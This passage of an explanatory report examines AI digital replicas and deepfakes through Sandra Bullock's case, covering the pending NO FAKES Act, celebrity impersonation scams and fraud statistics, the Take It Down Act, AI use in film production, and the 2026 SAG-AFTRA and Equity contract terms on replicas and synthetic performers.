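The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill in Congress, would fill several of these gaps. It would give every individual a federal right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. The right would cover only replicas that are highly realistic and "readily identifiable" as a particular person. This is the proposal's fourth appearance in about three years, according to *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, a summary by the law firm Manatt. The bill borrows from Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

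The right would be a form of property, but a living person could not sell it outright or lose it in bankruptcy. She could license it for up to ten years at a time, in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A child's license would be limited to five years and would need a court's approval. These conditions would not apply where a union agreement already dealt with digital replicas. After death the right would pass to the heirs for ten years, and they could renew it if they kept using it, up to a limit of 70 years.

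The bill would make it unlawful to show the public a replica of a person if whoever showed it knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that the person had not authorised it. It would also cover products designed mainly to copy specific people without permission. A general image generator would normally fall outside that rule, so Bullock could not use the bill against a company merely because its software could draw her.

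For the stranger's trailer, the most important change would be a removal procedure like the one for copyright:

1. Bullock, or someone acting for her, sends YouTube a signed notice that identifies her and the video. The notice must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and that no exception applies.
2. YouTube removes the video as soon as is practical, and also takes down matching copies that people upload later. It has no wider duty to search for replicas.
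3. The stranger can send a counter-notice under penalty of perjury, explaining why the removal was a mistake. He must sign it in front of a notary and agree that a US court may hear the case.
4. YouTube may then restore the video after at least 14 days, unless Bullock sues.

She could also ask a court clerk to order YouTube to identify him. If he lost in court, he would owe $5,000 per video or her losses plus his profits, whichever was greater. A company that is not an online platform would owe at least $25,000 per video. If Screen Culture had put an unauthorised replica of the same actor in all 23 of its *Fantastic Four* trailers, that actor could have claimed at least $575,000. A platform that had made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 for a single work.

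Neither an AI label nor a lack of advertisements would give the stranger a defence. The bill has exceptions for news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, and for uses that are "fleeting or negligible". A trailer that parodied *Practical Magic* could qualify, but a sincere one made by an eager fan probably would not. The bill would thus cover much of what Abdy called "exciting", and Bullock and Kidman, rather than the studio, would decide whether to allow it.

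Parents could sue on behalf of children under 18, which would help Bullock if someone copied her children's real faces. Invented faces might not be "readily identifiable" as anyone, although Bullock's own face in the same picture would be.

The bill has unusually broad support. Its lead sponsor, the Democrat Chris Coons, has eight Republican co-sponsors, including Marsha Blackburn, and seven Democratic ones. S&P Global described a coalition of Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms supporting it. YouTube and TikTok back it, and SAG-AFTRA published an open letter with more than 16,000 signatures, as Roll Call reported.

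Most of the opposition to the bill concerns free speech. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Mullin (2026) argued in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that the bill would make lawful speech easier to suppress. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, made the foundation's other main complaint, that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms of AI replicas. NetChoice, a technology industry group, said that platforms would have a financial reason to remove too much content and that the counter-notice system was unworkable.

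Supporters point to the bill's exceptions and to its counter-notice process, which Rep. Salazar's office, speaking for its House sponsors, presented as an added protection for free speech. Knowingly sending a false notice would also carry a penalty of at least $25,000, and a sender who failed to consider the exceptions in good faith would be treated as having known the notice was false. That should discourage a celebrity's lawyers from sending notices against every unflattering joke.

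The critics nevertheless have the stronger argument about incentives. A platform loses very little by wrongly removing a parody, but it may owe $25,000 for wrongly leaving up a replica, even if it tried to comply. The bill reduces this risk for a platform that reasonably believed a video was not a digital replica, but offers no similar relief to one that knew it was a replica and reasonably thought it was satire. The process also favors the person complaining, who needs only a signature, while the person defending a video needs a notary. After two weeks, a joke about the news may also have lost its relevance. Congress could fix these faults without giving up the right itself by extending the reasonable-belief rule to the exceptions and dropping the notary requirement.

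NetChoice's complaint that the bill would not create one national standard is also fair. The bill would block many new state laws on replicas in creative works but keep claims that existed on 2 January 2025. Bullock would benefit because she could still use California's law alongside the federal one.

The bill has not become law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June 2026, and McDermott (2026) reports in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* that the vote was unanimous. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reported that several senators raised First Amendment concerns but thought they could settle them before a full Senate vote. The committee sent an amended version to the Senate on 24 June.

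On 30 September, Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Republican who had supported it in committee, objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, says he was worried about the bill's effect on satire from sites such as The Onion and on AI videos like those President Trump shares. Blackburn replied that the bill was aimed at online scams and did not threaten free speech. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

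The House version went to the House Judiciary Committee on 20 May, according to Congress Docket's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). No report of a later vote in either chamber has surfaced, so the bill appears to be still pending in early December. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one. If it became law, it would take effect 180 days later and would not apply to trailers posted before its enactment.

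### What YouTube offers performers

Until Congress acts, a performer who wants an AI-made trailer taken down depends largely on the platform's own rules. YouTube tested its likeness detection tool with clients of Creative Artists Agency, a leading Hollywood talent agency, and opened it to members of its Partner Program in October 2025. To enrol at that stage, a creator gave YouTube a government ID and a short video of their face. The software then looked for that face in other people's uploads and listed possible matches for the creator to review.

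After a match, the person has to review the video and ask YouTube to remove it under its privacy rules, or make a copyright claim if it copies their own footage. YouTube then considers whether the video is realistic, whether it carries an AI label, whether it is parody or satire, and whether it shows a public figure in a sensitive situation, such as committing a crime or endorsing a product. YouTube would probably remove the fake face-cream advertisement, but it might well leave up a labelled fan trailer that Bullock had never agreed to. Its rules therefore give more weight to harm and deception than the NO FAKES Act would, and less to consent.

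The tool also flags genuine footage. For an actor with more than thirty years of films and interviews online, somebody might have to review a very long list. At launch, the tool detected faces but not voices, and it had no equivalent of the ad-revenue claim, so an actor could only ask for the video to come down.

To enroll, a person who wants to stop strangers from copying their face must give a large technology company a scan of it. Bullock was wary even of opening a public Instagram account, so she might reasonably hesitate to enroll.

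### Actors with less power to object

Bullock can be relaxed about AI copies of herself. If a fake trailer misled people, one denial from her would make the news, and the real film would soon replace the false impression. She also has lawyers, and the studio wanted her goodwill. An actor with two small television parts has none of these protections. A casting director who searches for that actor's name might see a fake first and have little else to compare it with.

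The law widens the gap between stars and little-known actors. The fee Bullock could have charged might make a claim worth bringing, but a little-known actor's fee would be small, and California's $750 minimum would not cover an afternoon of a lawyer's time. A court can order the loser to pay the winner's legal costs, but that helps only those who can find a lawyer willing to take the case. The NO FAKES Act's $5,000 minimum would therefore matter more to an unknown actor than to a star, as would a removal notice that anyone could send without suing. The slogan "Protecting Everyone", which promoted the bill on the cover of SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026) magazine, is fair on this point.

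Fame also attracts copying, however. Fake trailers rely on faces that viewers recognise, so stars probably face far more of these videos than other actors do. For lesser-known performers, the greater danger may come from employers. A newcomer who badly needs work may sign away the use of a digital replica to avoid losing the part. The bill's time limit and its requirement for a specific description would narrow such a licence, but they would not make the newcomer free to refuse it. Union rules on consent help with that, but they bind employers, not strangers who post videos on YouTube.

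Bullock's ease is good evidence that some performers do not feel harmed by some AI copies. It is weak evidence even about the trailers, because she had not watched them, and almost no evidence about actors who could not easily dismiss a bad copy.

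## What using AI "for evil" can mean

Bullock gave no examples of the people who "will use it for evil", so what she had in mind is uncertain. But impostors had already used her family's names to take money from strangers, and by the summer of 2026 AI-made videos showed her asking viewers for their phone numbers. Most people would consider both much closer to evil than a fan's trailer.

A use of AI is malicious if the person behind it means to harm someone, or knowingly accepts serious harm to someone in order to get what they want. An editor who forgets to label a convincing trailer may mislead thousands of people, but this is careless rather than malicious. A joke video of an actor who has just died may be tasteless and hurt the family without its maker meaning any harm. A trailer made without Bullock's permission may raise a legal issue under the right of publicity, but its maker may admire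 her. A malicious use need not succeed, so someone who uses a fake Bullock to ask for money has attempted fraud even if nobody pays.

The trailer channel Screen Culture is a harder case, because it reportedly removed the "concept trailer" label from videos once they were gaining views. If so, it misled people on purpose and for money. But most viewers lost only a few minutes, so "dishonest" seems a fairer word than "evil".

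### The impostors of 2025

On 2 February 2025 Bullock's younger sister, the pastry chef Gesine Bullock-Prado, posted an Instagram video showing fake Facebook accounts in her name. She had reported them all to Facebook's owner, Meta, but they were still up, according to The Independent's *Sandra Bullock issues rare statement about family’s safety amid social media scams*. She was also getting "weird & scary emails" from men who believed they were in a relationship with her sister. Someone posing as Bullock-Prado had apparently acted as the go-between, and some of the men had paid thousands of dollars.

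The next day, Bullock told *People* magazine that she did not use social media, that any account claiming to be her or someone close to her was fake, and that the family was helping the police. Najib (2025), in *Sandra Bullock shares 'deep concern' for family's safety after social media fraud*, adds that Bullock-Prado had called in local police herself and blamed "crime rings".

These reports concern impersonation and do not establish that anyone used AI. The sisters described fake accounts and private messages, which a fraudster can produce with little more than a name and some photographs. Bullock-Prado linked to a news story about a fraud that involved AI images of Brad Pitt, but only as a comparison. Bullock may well have been thinking of these impostors when she warned about evil fourteen months later, though she did not mention them on stage.

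### The AI-made Bullock videos of 2026

The evidence of AI is much stronger for a set of videos that the fact-checking website Lead Stories examined in July 2026. Tereszcuk's *Prebunk* describes clips in which a fake Bullock looks into the camera, insists that she is real and invites viewers to text her or tell her their personal problems. In one she has a British accent. Others show a mansion that viewers can visit or a new truck they can have if they send their address. Viewers are asked for phone numbers, addresses and personal details rather than money.

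All the examples were on TikTok, where the same clip often appeared on several accounts. One account's profile said it was her only real one. Another posted a copied clip with a caption that misspelled her surname. Copying makes the videos harder to remove, since taking down one account leaves the others running. Copying also makes it hard to tell whether one group runs all the accounts or several people are stealing from each other.

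Tereszcuk ran the truck video through a detection tool, Hive Moderation, which scored it 99.9% likely to be AI-generated. Someone would have to test the tool on many clips already known to be real or fake to learn how often such scores are wrong. The score also can't show who made the video or why. Tereszcuk documents no victims or losses, so we can only infer a fraudulent purpose from what the clips ask for. That inference is reasonable because a film star doesn't need strangers' home addresses, but some of the people running the accounts may only want views.

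Bullock joined Instagram in February 2026, which gave fans a real account to check the others against. Her posts there do not ask followers for personal information. However, fans can no longer assume that every Sandra Bullock account is fake, as they could in 2025, and have to work out which one is real.

### How a fraud moves from a video to a payment

A fraudster can use a public video to find people willing to reply. Anyone who sends a phone number already half believes the video, so the fraudster wastes little time on sceptics. The conversation then moves to private messages, where other users can't warn the victim and the platform that hosted the video can't see the messages.

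Romance fraudsters usually wait before asking for money. In *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, analyzes complaints it received and describes fraudsters who tailor their act to a person's online profile. Later they invent a crisis, or casually offer investment advice that leads to a fake trading site. Almost six in ten people who reported losing money to romance fraud in 2025 said it started on social media.

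A French woman's losses to a fake Brad Pitt began with a private message rather than a public video. *Sandra Bullock is collaborating with the police after social media scams* (Gomez, 2025) reports that someone claiming to be Pitt's mother contacted Anne, a 53-year-old interior designer, on Instagram and told her that Pitt "needed someone like me". As with the false Gesine, the first contact came from a supposed relative of the celebrity.

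The fake Pitt sent Anne poems and a picture of a passport, then proposed marriage. He promised her expensive gifts and had her pay €9,000 in customs fees to receive them, according to The Nightly's *Scammer using AI to pose as a sick Brad Pitt duped wife*. Later he said he needed money for kidney treatment because his divorce from Angelina Jolie had frozen his bank accounts, and Anne received AI-generated pictures of Pitt in a hospital bed. She divorced her husband during the scam. Belgian Police's *The "Love Scammers" have already caused millions of euros to be lost* puts her losses at €830,000 between February 2023 and June 2024. She later needed hospital treatment for severe depression.

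Proto Thema, citing the French news agency, reported that the fraudsters used AI, along with fake selfies and forged identity documents, to calm Anne's doubts. A skilled forger could have made the hospital pictures with older software, but AI made them cheap and quick to produce. Nobody can say how much of the €830,000 Anne would have paid without them.

### How much fraud is linked to AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the most useful US figures because it records whether complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center involved AI. Its "confidence/romance" category covers fraudsters who pose as a lover or as a relative in trouble. People reported losing $929 million to them in 2025, up 38% from 2024. Those aged 60 and over lost $584 million of it.

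| Type of fraud or crime, 2025 | Reported losses | Losses linked to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence/romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| All internet crime | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

The 2% for romance fraud is the share of complaints in which someone noticed or suspected AI and the complaint reflected it. The true share is probably higher, because victims can't report a fake picture they never spot, and better fakes are harder to spot. The FBI says many victims of investment fraud likewise do not realise how much AI may be involved. Investment fraud includes AI-made videos of celebrities recommending an investment, but some of the AI-linked complaints in that category may concern fraudsters who merely advertised an "AI" trading system.

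The 626 romance fraud complaints to the FBI that were linked to AI averaged about $30,000 in losses, compared with about $40,000 for all romance fraud complaints. These figures are no evidence that AI increases the loss from each fraud. AI may instead help fraudsters approach more people, which an average loss would not show.

The FTC's figures are larger but do not identify scams that used AI. In June the FTC (2026) reported that people lost $3.5 billion to impostors of all kinds in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. Its total and the FBI's may include some of the same victims, so adding them could count some losses twice. Neither agency counts false celebrities separately, and both miss most victims. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles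 consumer complaints.

### Sexual deepfakes and the Take It Down Act

A sexual deepfake harms the person it shows, whether or not it fools anyone. An AI label would stop a fraud from working, but it does little for a woman whose face a stranger has put on a naked body.

The US Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, made "knowingly publishing" intimate images of someone without their consent a federal crime, whether the images are real or AI-made, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains. Since 19 May 2026, platforms must also remove such an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. This duty covers websites and apps that carry users' posts, and a platform that breaks it faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

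The FTC enforces the platforms' duties. Shortly before the deadline, its chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the law. On the day of the deadline, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests or provide no way to make them. Newsroom America reported on 20 May that the agency had also sent warning letters to a dozen websites. The FTC (2026) says it is monitoring compliance and investigating violations, and in September it published instructions for people whose requests had not been met within 48 hours.

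The act would help Bullock against a sexual deepfake, but not against someone posing as her to ask for phone numbers or against the AI-made trailers, because neither involves intimate images. The NO FAKES Act would create a procedure for removing unauthorised replicas more generally, if Congress passed it.

### What caution can prevent

Bullock's remedy was to be "incredibly cautious" and aware. This is good advice for a fan who receives a message from a film star, provided that being cautious means following a rule about money rather than inspecting the picture. Tereszcuk suggests looking for AI labels, garbled writing and objects that move impossibly. These checks catch poor fakes but will work less well as the technology improves. The FTC (2026) advises people never to send money to someone they have not met in person. Anne would have kept her €830,000 by following that rule, however convincing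 the hospital pictures were.

But awareness is not a reliable defence once a fraud is under way. Anne told French television that she had at first thought the messages were fake, and the fraudsters answered her doubts with forged evidence. The FBI's Operation Level Up finds and warns people who are losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud. Of the 3,780 people it contacted in 2025, 78% did not know they were being cheated. The FBI estimates that its warnings saved victims about $226 million that year.

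Caution protected Bullock herself even less. In 2025 she had no social media accounts and had spent years hiding her children's faces, but impostors still used her name. Her sister, Bullock-Prado, was watching for fakes and reporting them several times a day, but only Meta could take them down. She praised Instagram for dealing with impostors and criticised Facebook for failing to. Meta runs both, which suggests that it could have done more.

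In September the US FTC (2026) asked for public comment on whether to change its impersonation rule to address the platforms' part in these scams. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the agency's complaint that platforms "profit from optimizing online ads for third parties", whether or not those parties are legitimate. A change aimed at advertising might not cover the TikTok clips, which seem to be ordinary posts. A bigger gap is that the rule does not appear to cover the impersonation of individuals such as Bullock. The FTC proposed extending it to individuals in 2024, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2024) reported, but in June 2026 the agency still described it as covering the impersonation of government agencies and businesses.

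Banks can sometimes stop the money after a victim has sent it. The FBI asked them to freeze payments in 3,900 cases in 2025 and saved $679 million, or 58% of what the criminals had tried to take. The share saved would probably be lower for romance fraud. The FBI's process depends on speed, and its report highlights cases such as fake invoices and hijacked bank accounts, which a victim may discover within days. Anne's payments were spread over more than a year, so a bank would have had to question them while she still believed they were legitimate.

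Police usually get involved even later. In January 2025, investigators on the French island of La Réunion, where Anne had filed her complaint, were trying to trace the accounts that had received her money, according to Free Malaysia Today's *France launches probe into AI Brad Pitt scam* (2025). Spanish police arrested five people from a separate gang accused of posing as Pitt to two women, according to Fortune's *Fake Brad Pitt swindles €352,000 from two Spanish victims* (2024).

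When the criminals are abroad, police often need many victims to come forward before they can act. In December 2025, Indian police working with the FBI broke up a call-centre ring that had cheated more than 600 Americans by posing as technical support staff and government officials. The FBI said Indian investigators took up the case partly because victims' complaints had revealed $48.7 million in losses. A fan who has paid someone impersonating Bullock can therefore still help investigators by reporting it, even if the money is gone.

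## When AI helps filmmakers and when it replaces them

Bullock wanted people to use AI "in a really constructive and creative way", and Abdy called it "a tool for the storytellers". Both descriptions are so broad that almost anyone selling AI to a studio would agree with them. Three questions can help test whether a particular use fits: who makes the creative decisions, whose work is no longer needed, and whether the people whom the AI copies or replaces agreed and were paid.

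The answers can conflict. A fan who makes an AI trailer chooses the scenes and probably puts nobody out of work, but Bullock did not agree to appear in it. A director who fills a stadium with AI-generated spectators may control every shot and copy nobody in particular, while two hundred extras lose a day's pay.

The best evidence of who made the creative decisions is whether someone could reject or change what the software produced. A person who types a request and takes the first result has left most of the choices to the software. Judging the effect on work means comparing a film's crew with the crew it would have had without AI, which is hard if the film would not have been made without it. Consent is easier to check for anyone who can see the contracts.

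### Ben Affleck's post-production tools

On 5 March 2026, six weeks before Bullock's interview, Netflix announced that it had bought InterPositive, a company that the actor and director Ben Affleck founded in 2022. InterPositive's software learns from a production's dailies, the raw footage from each day's shoot. Film-makers can use it to fill in a missing shot, reframe an existing one, correct the lighting or replace a background, according to TheWrap's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck’s AI Production Startup*. Bloomberg's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026) describes the software as a way to finish a film rather than create one from scratch.

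The software is a tool in Abdy's sense as far as creative decisions are concerned. The director has already cast the actors, staged the scene and shot most of it, and can reject the software's version of the rest. Netflix's technology chief, Elizabeth Stone, told TheWrap that the company would not require productions to use the software.

The effect on work is less clear. When an editor finds that a shot is missing, the production usually brings back some of the cast and crew. If software creates the shot instead, they lose that day's pay. People are also now paid to correct light and replace backgrounds, though they may keep their jobs and use the new software to work faster. Stone offered no estimate of time or money saved, and said the tool was not yet ready for every production.

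Consent depends partly on whose work the software was trained on. TheWrap first reported that InterPositive's model trained "solely" on the dailies of the film or series using it. TheWrap's *Inside Doug Liman’s $70 Million AI-Made Movie* later described a core model that InterPositive had built from its own footage, which each production could customise with its dailies. The later account is more plausible, because one film's dailies are very little material for building a video model, and Affleck's team had developed theirs on a soundstage. On either account, InterPositive did not train its model on other studios' films without permission, which is what Warner Bros. says Midjourney did.

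Affleck said the software could not give a character "a new set of reactions", since it learned from the performance the actor had already given in the dailies. That describes how he wants the tool to work. An actor who wanted to hold a studio to that limit would need it in a contract.

### Films by Doug Liman and Steven Soderbergh

Doug Liman, the director of *The Bourne Identity*, went much further with *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi*, a thriller about the unknown inventor of the digital currency. The film's billing as the first "fully-generated, studio-quality AI feature film" is misleading. Its cast includes Casey Affleck (Ben's brother), Gal Gadot and Pete Davidson, and the producers say audiences will see real footage of them acting. AI generated the locations and the lighting around them.

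TheWrap visited the set, a former car showroom in west London that the producers had covered in grey screens. The actors wore real costumes and used plain stairs and platforms in place of finished sets. Production designer Oliver Scholl had begun months earlier with drawings and 3D models, which the team gave the AI as reference images. Cinematographer Henry Braham lit each scene inside the AI program. Scholl contrasted this with asking ChatGPT for an image, where "you accept what you get". The shoot took 20 days, and the producers planned 30 weeks of post-production with 55 "AI artists".

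By this account, the people who usually make the main creative decisions still made them. The effect on jobs is harder to judge. The film employed 107 cast members, 100 crew on the shoot and 54 others, which TheWrap considered fairly normal for an independent film. But it had no conventional lighting department, and nobody built full sets. Head counts also leave out how long each person worked. A crew of 100 does 2,000 days of work in total on a 20-day shoot, but would do 6,000 on a 60-day shoot.

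The producers say that AI reduced the film's cost from more than $300 million to $70 million, a saving of about 77%. The A.V. Club's *Reports from Doug Liman's Big Gray AI Movie Box sound bleak* called the claim "frankly insane". No Film School's *Doug Liman Just Shot a $70M AI Thriller in a Gray Box* raised the possibility that the film was really a "tech demo" for Acme AI & FX, the company the producers founded around the process.

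The scepticism is justified. The producers themselves estimated that shooting the script conventionally, in about 200 locations from Antarctica to Las Vegas, would cost $300 million, and one of them, Ryan Kavanaugh, called that version "obviously unproducible". Nobody would have spent that much, so the $230 million difference is not a real saving. It would be fairer to compare the film with a $70 million thriller set in fewer places, or with one that used StageCraft, a Disney system that surrounds actors with a giant screen showing the background. The A.V. Club thought StageCraft was not hugely different from the film's method.

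Whether Liman's method added or removed jobs also depends on what would have been made without it. It gave work to more than 250 people if the alternative was no film at all, but it took work from electricians and carpenters if the alternative was a less ambitious script shot on real locations.

Consent is also less simple than the producers suggest. Kavanaugh said that "the performances are the performances," but World of Reel, a film blog, had described earlier plans to let AI adjust actors' lips, faces and bodies if needed. The A.V. Club, citing Deadline, reported that the film would also feature AI versions of Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Vladimir Putin, played by other actors. Affleck and Gadot chose to take part, but probably nobody asked Putin for his consent. Kavanaugh's assurance can also hardly cover the actors playing these roles if software gives them someone else's face.

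Steven Soderbergh's documentary about John Lennon is a more modest case. Soderbergh has described using AI for dreamlike images rather than realistic scenes. An animator might otherwise have drawn them and may have lost a commission, but such images need not attribute new words to Lennon. An AI-generated Lennon saying something new would be a digital replica of a man who died in 1980, and only his estate could give permission. In a documentary, it could also mislead viewers about what he said.

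### Digital replicas and synthetic performers

A synthetic performer is an AI-made character that looks like an actor but, unlike a digital replica, does not copy any particular one. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, a fictional young woman whom the Dutch producer Eline Van der Velden introduced in 2025. SAG-AFTRA responded that Norwood was a computer-generated character, not an actor, and that the program behind it had been trained on the work of countless performers without permission or payment.

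In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, says he sees "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". But a studio that wants a replica has to deal with a person who can refuse or name a price, while no particular person can do so for a synthetic performer, even if the software learned from thousands of performances. Replicas are the greater threat to a star like Bullock. Synthetic performers are the greater threat to an actor who plays small roles, such as a nurse with three lines, because the audience doesn't care who plays the nurse.

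SAG-AFTRA's contract uses a narrower definition. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), a "Synthetic" is made with generative AI and fills a role for which the producer has hired no real performer. Its makers must intend it to pass for a real performer, and it must do so. It must not be recognisable as an identifiable performer or have a real person's voice.

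An AI-generated dragon is therefore not a Synthetic, and an AI-generated nurse voiced by a real actor doesn't seem to be one either. That could become a sizeable gap if producers start hiring one voice actor for a dozen such characters.

### The 2026 SAG-AFTRA agreement

SAG-AFTRA negotiated the contract with the AMPTP, which represents the major studios and streaming services in talks with Hollywood unions. The negotiations ran from 9 February to 15 March and from 27 April to 2 May, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026), so Bullock spoke between the two rounds. In June, members approved the deal with 91.42% in favour on a turnout of 19.25%, TheWrap reported in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Fewer than 18% of eligible members therefore voted for it. The agreement runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030, according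 to Screen Daily.

The previous contract, from 2023, already required an actor's consent for most uses of a replica. A producer could ask for consent to several films or episodes at once, but had to name each one and describe the use reasonably specifically, as SAG-AFTRA's *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* explained. The 2026 agreement adds to these protections, according to the Association of Talent Agents:

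- A producer who builds a replica from the film's own footage must follow the same rules as one who scans the actor.
- Producers may digitally alter a performance without new consent if they stay within what the actor performed or the script called for. They can no longer rely on a script that the actor had not received by the last day of filming the scene.
- If a producer uses a replica that someone else made, such as one the actor already had, the actor must get at least the union's daily rate. The actor also gets residuals, which are payments for reuse, wherever a live performance would earn them.
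- Producers need consent to dub an actor into another language with a replica, for films that start shooting on or after 1 July 2027.
- During a strike, producers may not use a replica where they need consent and the actor could refuse to work.
- Producers must limit access to replicas and take reasonable steps to protect them. They remain responsible for a replica they transfer to another company unless the union approves the new owner's finances and that company accepts the same duties in writing.

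These terms improve pay and security more than they protect an actor's freedom to refuse. In its guidance on the 2023 contract, SAG-AFTRA told members that a producer could decline to hire someone who would not consent to a replica. The new agreement requires producers to have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan an actor, but they do not have to volunteer it. This leaves actors who want a part without being scanned only slightly better off.

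The protection against AI training is weaker still. If a producer sells an outside company a licence to train a public AI system on actors' performances, it must notify the union and, on request, meet to discuss the licence and any payment, but the clause does not require the actors' consent.

The producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and declare that they "do not intend" to put a synthetic performer in a human role that a person would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. A producer who wants to use one must notify the union and bargain on a strict schedule. If a producer breaks these commitments, including the loosely worded "do not intend" promise, the union can take the dispute to arbitration, where a neutral outsider decides it, and ask for more than a human actor would have earned.

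Before the talks, people in the industry expected SAG-AFTRA to ask for a "Tilly Tax", which would have required a producer using a synthetic performer to pay a union actor's wage for the role into a compensation fund. Studio sources told TheWrap that the AMPTP would not accept this while such performers remained hypothetical for the studios. A tax would have been simpler to administer, but the clause at least requires producers to have a good reason for using a synthetic performer, which the tax would not have done.

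If Bullock produces and acts in another film under the agreement before July 2030, she will have rights over her own replicas and will have to respect her fellow actors' rights over theirs.

### A casting dispute under the clause

In a hypothetical thriller, a hotel's night clerk witnesses a murder, speaks to the police and later falls from the roof. An actor would cost $20,000 and an AI-generated clerk $5,000 (all sums in this example are invented). The producer wants the AI version, so she notifies SAG-AFTRA and they begin bargaining.

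She argues first that the fall is dangerous. The union replies that she could hire an actor for the dialogue and use that actor's digital replica for the fall. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that the union would make this argument when producers raise safety. The agreement requires a producer to show that a synthetic performer adds significant value compared with both a live actor and a digital replica, so danger will rarely be enough to justify using one.

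Next, she says the director wants a face that no viewer has seen before, but plenty of union members could provide one. She then argues that an AI clerk would let the director rewrite the scene during editing. This is a better argument, but a replica could allow much of the same rewriting if the actor agreed to the changes. The remaining reason to use an AI clerk is the $15,000 saving.

Crabtree-Ireland expects the whole process to take about a month. If an actor could film the role in two days, she might hire one just to avoid the delay.

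If she goes ahead without an agreement, her risk depends on the damages an arbitrator could award. If she has an even chance of losing and the arbitrator can award only the actor's lost $20,000, her expected loss is $10,000, less than the $15,000 she saves. If the award would be $100,000, her expected loss rises to $50,000, and going ahead makes no sense. The agreement permits awards above the actor's pay but does not guarantee them, so her decision depends largely on how big an award she expects.

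Her case would be stronger if the clerk were a computer that appears to guests as a human hologram. Crabtree-Ireland acknowledged that producers might want a synthetic performer to play a synthetic character. She could argue that the clerk is not a "human role", or that an artificial look adds something to the film. The union could answer that actors have played robots and computers for decades.

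Insiders told TheWrap that the contract doesn't define "significant additional value." This is a good objection, especially when it comes to money. If a lower cost counts as value, nearly every synthetic performer will qualify. The words "to the motion picture" suggest that it doesn't count, since a saving goes to the studio rather than the film. But a producer could argue that she spent the savings on better stunts. Adding a sentence to the contract to specify that lower cost is not enough would have removed most of the doubt.

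A vague standard can still work. American union contracts commonly allow dismissal only for "just cause", and arbitrators have given that phrase a fairly settled meaning over many cases. Crabtree-Ireland argues that uncertainty "is itself a deterrent", because a company that uses a synthetic performer risks losing in arbitration. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, thinks disputes on real projects will help the two sides write a more concrete standard next time.

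However, a large studio can afford to risk a test case. Even if early rulings go against the actors, they will have no right to strike over AI until 2030, as RedShark News' *No more strikes?* points out. The contract would normally have lasted three years, but the studios proposed a fourth, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026).

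The comparison with replicas makes synthetic performers harder to justify, but it does so by counting a digital replica as human performance. If a star's replica does a fall in place of a stunt performer, the star has agreed to it and is paid. The stunt performer has no say and loses the work, much as they would to a synthetic performer.

### The British offer

In November 2026, Equity, the UK performers' union, asked nearly 8,000 members to vote on a three-year agreement with Pact, the trade body for British film and television producers. EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) relies on The Guardian for most of its detail on the AI terms because Equity's public summary did not set them out.

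| AI terms | SAG-AFTRA agreement | Equity–Pact offer |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to replicas | For most uses; a producer can cover several films at once by naming and describing each | For each project |
| Payment for replicas | Yes, with a new minimum for replicas the producer did not make | Yes |
| Replicas during a strike | Not where the producer needs consent | Not where the producer needs consent |
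| Training AI on performances | Notice and discussion of some paid licences | No explicit protection |
| Period | July 2026 to June 2030 | January 2027 to December 2029, if members accept |

The British rule is meant to end "blanket consent", according to Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026). An actor's consent to a replica in one film would not cover its sequel five years later. In practice, the rule may differ little from the American one, which already requires producers who want consent for several films to say which ones.

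Equity's general secretary, Paul W Fleming, called the terms "the best AI provisions in the business" (Creamer, 2026, *Equity secures AI protections for performers*). That is hard to accept on AI training, because Equity sought a rule of informed consent and did not get one, while the American agreement at least requires producers to talk. The training terms fall a little short of the minimum Equity set after the American vote in June, when it said it would "accept no less than the global industry standard", according to the law firm Wiggin.

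American turnout was low, but Equity's members had seemed more willing to take action. In a non-binding ballot that closed in December 2025, turnout was 75.1%, and 99.6% of voters said they would refuse to be digitally scanned on set to win AI protections. They also needed a contract more, because UK law gives people no general right over their own image.

The ballot on the offer closed on 30 November, and no report of the result has appeared. If members accepted, producers working under the agreement must ask for permission for each project starting in January; otherwise, the new terms are not binding.

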